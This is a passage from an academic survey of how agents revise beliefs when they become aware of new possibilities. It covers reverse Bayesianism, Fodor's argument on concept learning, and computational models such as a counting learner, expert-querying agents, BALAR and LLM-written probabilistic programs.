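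Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to separate the credences a discovery affects from those it doesn't. In their model, a possibility assigns true or false to each basic proposition the agent is aware of. Adding a proposition about language difficulty changes every possibility, because each must now specify the difficulty too. "Thriller" used to correspond to two possibilities, a French thriller and a German one, and now corresponds to four different ones. The agent has replaced the old space with a new one, and nothing guarantees that a credence should carry over. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the conditional principle can reasonably fail in an expansion.

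They still think the ratios should stay fixed when a discovery is irrelevant to the comparison. Many discoveries are, but their test of relevance uses the agent's credences after the discovery, so the agent must decide what to think about the new possibility before it can tell whether the rule applies.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save reverse Bayesianism by dividing the process into two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out which propositions in its new state correspond to which old ones. In belief extension, it then assigns credences using a version of the rule that takes these correspondences into account. He recommends that the agent keep its earlier reasoning about how the possibilities are related wherever the discovery doesn't affect that reasoning.

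This might separate Mahtani's cases. You reasoned about the coin in terms of its two sides and added the lion as a detail, so you carry over heads and tails. You reasoned about the shower in terms of particular people, so you carry over the landlord and Bob. But the result then depends mostly on the first stage, where Roussos's model leaves it to the agent to decide which propositions correspond.

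### Arguments for conditioning, applied to discovery

Bayesians defend conditioning with examples and with formal arguments that it leads to better decisions or more accurate credences. Pettigrew adapts six of these formal arguments to awareness growth and finds that they no longer all lead to the same conclusion.

In two of the arguments, the best plan for changing your credences is the one with the highest expected value by your present credences. To work this out, you would need credences about the ways your awareness might grow. But as soon as you consider a specific new possibility, your awareness has already grown. These arguments therefore place no limit on how you change your credences when your awareness grows.

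Another pair requires your present credences to be a weighted average of those you might adopt later. This condition is very weak. If you give left and right 1/2 each, you could plan to lower "left" to 5/12 on learning one political distinction and raise it to 7/12 on learning another. The average is still 1/2, even though neither change is justified.

The remaining arguments use your old credences to calculate which new credences have the best expected performance. In a refinement, the best new credences keep the same values for the old possibilities. In an expansion, you can't do this calculation because your old credences don't cover all the possibilities.

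Pettigrew thinks that requiring probabilities to stay the same in every refinement is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give liberal, centrist and conservative 1/3 each. You then learn that liberals may be ordoliberals or classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four views 1/4, since you would have done so from the start had you known about them. "Liberal" then rises to 1/2 while "conservative" falls to 1/4. One could object that the result depends on how finely someone divides each category. Pettigrew replies that, in politics at least, the usual levels of classification are no guide to how common a view is.

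In his view, the arguments for keeping old credences work only while those credences still have authority for you. They tend to lose it when you realize you would have started with different ones if you had known about the new possibility. Learning of a new political view may therefore change your opinions about Jan but not about the number of white rhinos.

This test seems to give the right answer in the harder examples too. If you had always known about Stonehenge coins, you would still have given heads a probability of one half. If the doctor had always known about the new disease, she would have diagnosed some of her flu patients differently. But the test depends on a judgment about what you would have thought, and no formula supplies that judgment. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality determines when you should stop relying on your old credences.

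### Doubts about the old credences

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even a small doubt about its old credences can make an agent appear to violate the rule. His agent considers several probability functions, has a degree of confidence in each, and acts on the one it is most confident in. When it becomes aware of something new, it applies reverse Bayesianism both to the functions and to its confidence in them.

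Suppose the agent has confidence 0.9 in a probability function that gives rain 1/2, and confidence 0.1 in one that gives rain 2/3. It acts on the first because it trusts that one most. Then it thinks of wind for the first time, and each function has to divide its probabilities between windy and calm weather. The rule allows many divisions. Suppose the agent considers ten ways of dividing the first function and gives each a confidence of 0.09, but considers only one way of dividing the second, which keeps the full 0.1. The second is now the single most trusted function, so the agent acts as if rain had a probability of 2/3. To an outside observer, thinking about wind has changed the odds of rain from 1:1 to 2:1.

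The result depends on the agent acting on only one function. If it averaged all its functions, weighted by its confidence in each, the probability of rain would be about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper acknowledges that choosing the most trusted function isn't fully Bayesian. He offers the model as a generalization of the rule, meant for ideas that make people reconsider their whole outlook. He still expects reverse Bayesianism to be useful in economics, for example in studying how the best set of contracts changes as the parties become aware of more.

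### Whether people keep the ratios

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule in two pre-registered experiments. Participants formed beliefs and then encountered events they had not foreseen. Their updated beliefs did not systematically depart from the old ratios. Participants also didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one.

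The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds that people kept to the rule when the changed world still contained elements of the old one, but eventually replaced their old model with an entirely different one when a complete change of regime was possible. This resembles Pettigrew's description of old credences losing their authority, and suggests that people treat the fixed ratio as a default.

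In an earlier experiment, Wenjun Ma and Schipper tested the assumption that attitudes to risk stay the same as awareness grows, and could not reject it. Schipper cautions that participants learned only of additional outcomes in some lotteries, not of anything that might transform their outlook. Finding no systematic departure also doesn't show that each person follows the rule, since individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

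### Expecting to be surprised

The agent in Karni and Vierø's original model makes no allowance for future discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2016) later described an agent that expects to learn of consequences it can't yet imagine. This agent has a degree of belief that an act will lead to such a consequence, and it assigns the consequence a utility, though the consequence may not exist. They derive both the degree of belief and the utility from the agent's choices, and they keep the spirit of reverse Bayesianism for credences in familiar possibilities.

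An agent of this kind can decide whether to isolate the patient, which the doctor couldn't do when she left the probability of the catch-all blank. Suppose isolation lowers utility by 2 units, whatever the illness. If the doctor gives an unknown illness a probability of 0.1 and values the disaster it could cause at −50, she expects to lose 5 units by not isolating the patient, so she isolates them. At a probability of 0.02, she would expect to lose only 1 unit and would not isolate them.

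This doctor must assign the unknown a value as well as a probability. The value is hard to justify because she can't list the outcomes it is supposed to summarize. The unknown illness might be harmless, or much worse than anything she has seen. Her choices may reveal how cautious she is about it without showing that her caution is reasonable.

A later discovery can take its probability from a reserve of this kind, as it did from the catch-all, so flu and a cold keep their exact probabilities and not just their ratio. De Canson treats every discovery as a refinement and so would describe them all this way. Karni and Vierø's models describe how an agent might prepare for a new possibility and adjust to it, but not how anyone thinks of one. The doctor, for instance, learned about the new disease from a colleague.

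## Programs that learn concepts and extend their own models

Somebody had to think of the new disease before the doctor could hear of it. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can gain a fundamentally new concept by learning. Researchers have since written programs that seem to come close to doing so. Some build concepts out of simpler ones, and others add variables to their own models while they run.

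### Fodor's argument

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see objects of various shapes, colours and sizes and work out the rule, such as "small or red", that makes an object a "dax". Rule and Piantadosi explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) that learners in such experiments combine concepts they already have into hypotheses and test these against the examples. Fodor thought that only this counted as learning. A blow to the head might also leave someone with a new concept, but it would not give them evidence for anything.

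His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it is and confirming it from experience.
2. The learner has to state the hypothesis using concepts it already has.
3. If it can do so, the new concept is a combination of old ones, which the learner could already express.
4. If it can't, it has no hypothesis to test.

Learning therefore never gives a mind a more expressive language than the one it started with. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no code you write will let Python express something it couldn't express before.

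In 1981 Fodor went further, arguing that almost every concept with its own word, including "carburetor", is primitive (not built from other concepts) and so unlearned. By the time of *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the transcript of a symposium, his argument no longer depended on that claim. Even if "bachelor" means "unmarried man", he said, anyone who can test that hypothesis can already think about unmarried men, and so already has the concept. He added that an unlearned concept need not be innate, because experience might trigger it without being evidence for it.

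The proof that conditioning never enlarges the event algebra supports part of Fodor's argument, since a Bayesian learning what a dax is ends with the same list of rules it started with. His argument also needs the premise that testing hypotheses is the only way to learn. The proof covers only one method of revising credences and does not rule out others.

Fodor's limit is also looser than the limit on conditioning. It allows whatever the learner could build from its primitives, while conditioning can only revise credences that the agent already has. Suppose a doctor has credences in "fever" and "rash" but, like de Finetti's agent, has never considered "fever and rash". The doctor could easily build this proposition, so Fodor would not count it as new, but conditioning can't supply the missing credence.

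Some psychologists reject Fodor's premise. At the symposium, Jean Mandler argued that babies form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in simpler spatial terms, not by testing hypotheses. Their concept of an animal, for example, is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically, and responds to other things without touching them. But Mandler takes the sixteen or so basic spatial notions to be innate, so her theory doesn't explain how anyone could add to them. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis complain that most replies to Fodor stay too close to his own terms and so never explain how people acquire new primitive concepts.

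### What a learner could express and what it has constructed

Rule and Piantadosi grant that learning may never increase what a mind can express in principle. They think people probably have no more expressive power of this kind to gain. But memory and time are limited, and in practice combining old concepts greatly changes what a person can think about.

The dax experiment shows how large the difference can be. Four independent yes-or-no features give 16 kinds of object. A concept can pick out any subset of these kinds, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible concepts. These make up the latent hypothesis space, everything the learner could build. A participant may have thought of a dozen of them, which make up the constructed space. If the language also lets a definition refer to itself, the latent space can be infinite, as it is for Solomonoff's prior over programs.

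Computer models of this kind of learning often explore the latent space by random sampling, so they never have to store all of it at once. One common method starts from a single hypothesis and makes a random change, such as replacing "red" with "round". It then scores each version by multiplying the version's prior by the probability that the version gives to the data. The program always adopts the new version if it scores higher, and adopts it half the time if it scores half as high.

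The search uses the same scores that conditioning would, but the random change isn't conditioning. A theorem justifies the change by showing that, given long enough, the search spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to the probability that conditioning over the whole latent space would give it. A search that stops early has no such guarantee and may not have reached the best hypothesis.

Whether the learner gains a new concept then depends on which space we treat as its event algebra. The latent space stays fixed, but the constructed space grows whenever the search builds something new. The prior also provides the rule the doctor lacked for how much probability to give a new disease. If a hypothesis's prior depends only on how it is built, a formula gives its weight relative to any other hypothesis as soon as somebody builds it. The programmer still has to choose the formula and the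 primitives.

### Learning to count

Young children can recite number words before they know what most of them mean. A child might hand over one toy when asked for one, but a handful when asked for any other number. Over the following months, the child learns "two" and then "three". Then, quite suddenly, the child understands how to find the right word for larger sets by counting.

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published a Bayesian model of this sequence in 2012. Its hypotheses are programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. The model builds them from a few primitives:

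- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- operations on sets, such as taking away one member
- "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- a step to the next word in a memorized list
- recursion, which lets a program use itself as one of its own steps

The prior favours short programs and penalizes recursion. The data are sets of objects paired with number words. Each word appears about as often as it does in recordings of adults talking to children, so words for small numbers are the most common.

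With little data, the most probable program gives the right word only for sets of one. With more data, it also does so for sets of two, and then three. Eventually a recursive program becomes the most probable. If the set has one member, this program returns "one". Otherwise it takes a member away, finds the word for what remains, and returns the next word in the memorized list of number words. Given three toys, it removes two of them one at a time, reaches "one", and then steps forward twice to "three". The same instructions work for any set, up to the end of that list.

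The learner adopts the recursive program late because that program has a low prior. Suppose the odds start at about a million to one in favour of the program that handles only three words, and each labelled set of four or more objects multiplies the recursive program's odds by four. Ten such sets would make the two programs about equally probable, but adults don't often talk to toddlers about sets that large.

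The psychologist Susan Carey gives a rival account in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Infants can keep track of about three individual objects and have a rough sense of larger amounts, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. In Carey's account, children first learn the number words as a meaningless list. They match the first few words to small sets, notice that the next word goes with one more object, and extend this pattern to the whole list. Carey calls this process bootstrapping and holds that it increases the child's expressive power, which would make Fodor wrong.

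The 2012 model's expressive power never grows. Its counting program combines taking one away, moving to the next word, and recursion, all of which were available from the start. Fodor's defenders can make a similar objection to Carey, since a child has to be able to think "the next word goes with one more object" before confirming it. The natural reply is that the child could already express the counting rule but had not yet constructed it. That seems a fair description of what learning to count achieves, but it is a more modest claim than Carey's. The model also shows only that these primitives would be enough, not that two-year-olds have them.

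Lance Rips and colleagues had also objected to bootstrapping, arguing that the child's evidence fits equally well with a list that goes back to "one" after some large number. In the model, a program for a list that loops is longer, so it starts with a lower prior, and it would become the more probable program only if the child heard people count that way.

### An agent that asks what it is missing

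The counting model can build everything it needs from its primitives. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts without some of the variables that matter, can't build them from what it has, and gets them by questioning an expert. The expert is simulated, and the work predates the use of language models for this purpose.

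In one task, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The full problem has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, which makes 256 combinations of state and action. At first the robot knows about only one variable (whether its owner has coffee) and one action (moving). It can't observe rain because it has no variable for rain.

Three kinds of event make its model grow:

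- The expert sees the robot doing badly and recommends an action that it didn't know about.
- The expert recommends an action on one occasion and advises against it on another, although the two occasions look identical to the robot. The robot asks which variable was different.
- The robot can't find any rule that fits all the rewards it has received. It asks for an unknown variable that affects the reward.

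The robot recognizes these last two conflicts because it assumes that the expert is infallible and that the reward depends only on the state. Under these strict assumptions, such conflicts would be impossible if its list of variables were complete. If the expert were fallible or the rewards noisy, the robot could attribute the conflicts to chance, as doctors often do with one odd test result.

When the robot learns of a new variable, it has to revise its beliefs about what affects what. Suppose it thinks that only rain affects whether it gets wet, with probability 0.8, and that nothing it knows of does, with probability 0.2. Then it hears about umbrellas. In the experiments, the agent moves a tenth of each old hypothesis's probability to a version that includes the new variable:

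| What affects getting wet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Rain and the umbrella | not listed | 0.08 |
| The umbrella alone | not listed | 0.02 |

The old hypotheses keep their ratio of four to one, as in reverse Bayesianism. The robot's earlier records don't include whether it had an umbrella, so it discards them and keeps only a summary of its conclusions. After that, it learns by conditioning again.

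In Innes and Lascarides's experiment, averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, the coffee robot learned the best policy. A version that erased its beliefs at every discovery also learned it, but more slowly. A factory task with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations gave similar results over 20 runs of 10,000 steps. When the expert tolerated larger mistakes, the coffee robot never learned about the action of fetching an umbrella, because staying dry added little to its reward.

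Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, extend the method to one-off decisions. In their example, which is close to the disease case, an agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered gene that makes the drug harmful. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. The agent started with one outcome variable and one action, and in 5,000 trials it reached the best policy for all three problem sizes.

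Neither asking the expert nor adding the variable is conditioning. Innes and Lascarides justify both steps with a proof that the agent's average loss eventually falls to the level the expert tolerates, provided that every missing variable matters to the best policy. The proof assumes that the expert knows the whole problem and always answers truthfully in a language agreed in advance. This is a good model of how a doctor might learn of a disease from a colleague, and of when the doctor ought to ask, but it requires a colleague who already has the concept.

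### Writing a model for the occasion

A language model can suggest a missing variable even when no expert knows the true problem. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write a small probabilistic model for each new situation. The goal is to explain how people can reason sensibly about things they have never modelled before, such as who will win a friend's canoe race.

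The system reads a short story about a sports tournament and some questions about the athletes. It then works through five steps:

1. The language model translates the reported results and the questions into code.
2. It describes in English what else might matter, for instance that strong athletes row faster and that effort varies from race to race.
3. It lists which variables depend on which.
4. It turns this description into a program that simulates tournaments at random.
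5. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, throws away every run that disagrees with the reported results, and uses the rest to answer the questions.

The first four steps create the outcome space, and the fifth is conditioning. In one story, an athlete called Kay strains a shoulder muscle and cannot pull as hard afterwards. The language model adds a variable for the injury and multiplies Kay's pulling strength by 0.7 in later matches. A tug-of-war model written in advance would not have had this variable.

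Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read detailed descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon. In the second, 80 people read less detailed ones. For the third, 20 people invented new details such as injuries and energy drinks, and another 20 judged nine stories that included them. The system generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. It also matched people's answers better than the same language model did alone, except in biathlon, where the two did about equally well. The system's advantage was greatest for the stories with invented details. The language model alone tended to give upsets too much weight, sometimes inferring from a single loss that a fast runner was slow.

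The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is far weaker than today's models. Wong and colleagues expected stronger models to give better answers unaided, but also to write better programs. Their system copied the examples in its instructions too closely. It also often failed to account for the effect of an injury in one match on later matches, until the researchers gave it a library of functions for reasoning about time.

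Ideally, the system would condition on everything the person knows. Wong and colleagues hope that the small model will give nearly the same answer, but nobody can calculate the ideal answer to check. Savage thought that choosing a small world might come down to judgment, and here a language model supplies that judgment. Its candidates in the first three steps have to score well by its own assessment, while the finished program only has to run. The experiments support this as an account of how people think, but they don't show that people ought to think this way.

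The language model reads the tournament results before it writes the prior, so the same results could influence the answer twice. The system also builds a new model for each story and has no rule for carrying credences over from earlier models.

One could apply the same method to the digit case. A program that draws the digit at random would give "odd" a probability of one half, while a program that calculates the digit would give it 1 or 0. Conditioning inside either program can't determine which program to write.

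### Adding a dimension during a conversation

In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) describe a system that enlarges a model already in use. BALAR helps a language model question someone whose request is unclear. In their example, a patient writes, "I've been having headaches lately." The language model proposes two dimensions, which together give six states: whether blood vessels are involved, and whether the pattern is episodic, chronic or acute. The language model rates each value as likely, neutral or unlikely, and a fixed table converts the ratings into probabilities. It also writes questions and estimates how a patient in each state would answer them.

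An ordinary program then chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty and conditions on the reply. In the example, one reply raises the probability of "vascular and episodic" from 0.19 to 0.59.

BALAR measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when one state is certain and about 2.6 bits when six states are equally probable. It has a target, such as the entropy of a belief that gives one state 0.9 and divides the rest evenly. For six states, that is about 0.7 bits. BALAR adds a dimension when it runs out of questions or when:

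current entropy − target entropy > λ × (expected reduction from the best question) × (rounds left)

Suppose the entropy is 2.3 bits, which leaves a gap of 1.6 bits, ten rounds remain, and λ, which controls how readily the system expands, is 1. If the best question is expected to remove 0.1 bits, ten rounds would remove about 1 bit at most, so BALAR adds a dimension. If it is expected to remove 0.2 bits, the remaining rounds might close the gap, so BALAR keeps asking.

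This test detects indecision rather than a poor fit between the model and the evidence. If a patient has an undescribed disease but answers as a migraine patient would, BALAR will become confident of the wrong diagnosis. The gap will then be zero, and the system will stop and answer without looking for another explanation.

When BALAR does expand, the language model reads the conversation, proposes a new dimension and assigns probabilities to its values. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the state with probability 0.59 splits into states with 0.354 and 0.236. The old totals stay the same, so this is refinement. The patient's earlier answers can affect the new dimension only through the probabilities the language model assigned after reading them, because the system conditions the new dimension only on later answers.

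Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on three sets of problems. With the language model Qwen2.5-32B, it beat the best rival method on all three:

| Problems | Number | Relative gain over the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | 100 | 14.6% |
| Puzzles about strange situations | 100 | 38.5% |
| Medical diagnoses | 140 | 30.5% |

In the medical cases, BALAR was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a system that had all the patient's information. These figures come from the settings that did best on those same problems. When Echarghaoui and colleagues chose the settings on half the problems and tested them on the other half, BALAR led in four of six comparisons across two language models.

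When they also switched expansion off in the medical cases, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 58.6%, a difference of 13 patients out of 140. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. Without expansion, the system also couldn't write new questions, so some of the benefit may have come from better questions rather than a better outcome space.

The formal justification for expansion is a theorem about how much the new dimensions reveal about the correct answer. If each proposal is on average at least half as informative as the best one available, a series of expansions will capture at least 39% of the information that the best series of the same length could. But nobody has measured how informative the language model's proposals are. The theorem also assumes a fixed pool of candidate dimensions, so the proof relies on a latent space that the program never lists.

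The medical problems are multiple-choice, so the possible diagnoses are fixed before the conversation starts. A new dimension can help BALAR choose among them, but it can't add a diagnosis.

### Giving up a causal model after a surprise

An agent can also change its model because the evidence contradicts it. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study agents that believe in one or more causal models, act on them, and sometimes observe something that those models rule out. In their main example, a British governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt the snakes. Instead, some people breed them for the money, and many of the snakes escape.

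| | Governor's prediction | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| No bounty | Snake level 1, utility −2 | Snake level 1, utility −2 |
| Bounty | Snake level 0, utility −1 | Snake level 2, utility −5 |

The governor is certain of his model, so he assigns probability 0 to a snake level of 2. If he observes that level, conditioning on it would require dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give him a conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to Karl Popper and de Finetti. It contains his ordinary credences and a set of backup credences for each observation he considers impossible. He conditions as usual until he makes such an observation, then switches to the backup for it, which here is the true model, and cancels the bounty.

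The switch is partly justified because the new model can explain what the old one couldn't. But many other models might do that, such as one in which a flood drove snakes in from the countryside. The rules for conditional probability systems don't determine which explanation the governor should adopt. Halpern and colleagues treat the backup credences as an analyst's description of how he will react, not as beliefs he already holds. The analyst has also listed every variable in advance, including snake breeding, so their theory describes how someone changes models but not how anyone invents one.

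An agent with a false model may never be surprised. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. Since they never skip a day, they don't find out that the sun would rise anyway.

Other agents keep changing their minds. Suppose someone can pull one of two levers and is sure that one pays 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay 50% of the time. While she pulls the right-hand lever, it pays only half the time, which convinces her that the left-hand one is better. She switches, the same thing happens, and she goes on switching back and forth forever. If she compared her long-run results from both levers, she would see that neither of her models fits. But no single result is impossible under either model, so she never turns to her backup credences.

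Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that expects to be surprised without knowing how. It gives each action a probability of leading to a surprise, and it gives the surprise a value, much as Karni and Vierø's later agent does with consequences it can't yet imagine. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and can't surprise the agent. An experiment is worth only 6 under the agent's current model, but has a 20% chance of revealing something unforeseen, which the agent values at 30. The experiment is then worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6, or 10.8, so the agent tries it, but it wouldn't if the familiar action were worth 12. The agent has more reason to look for a new model when its known options are poor.
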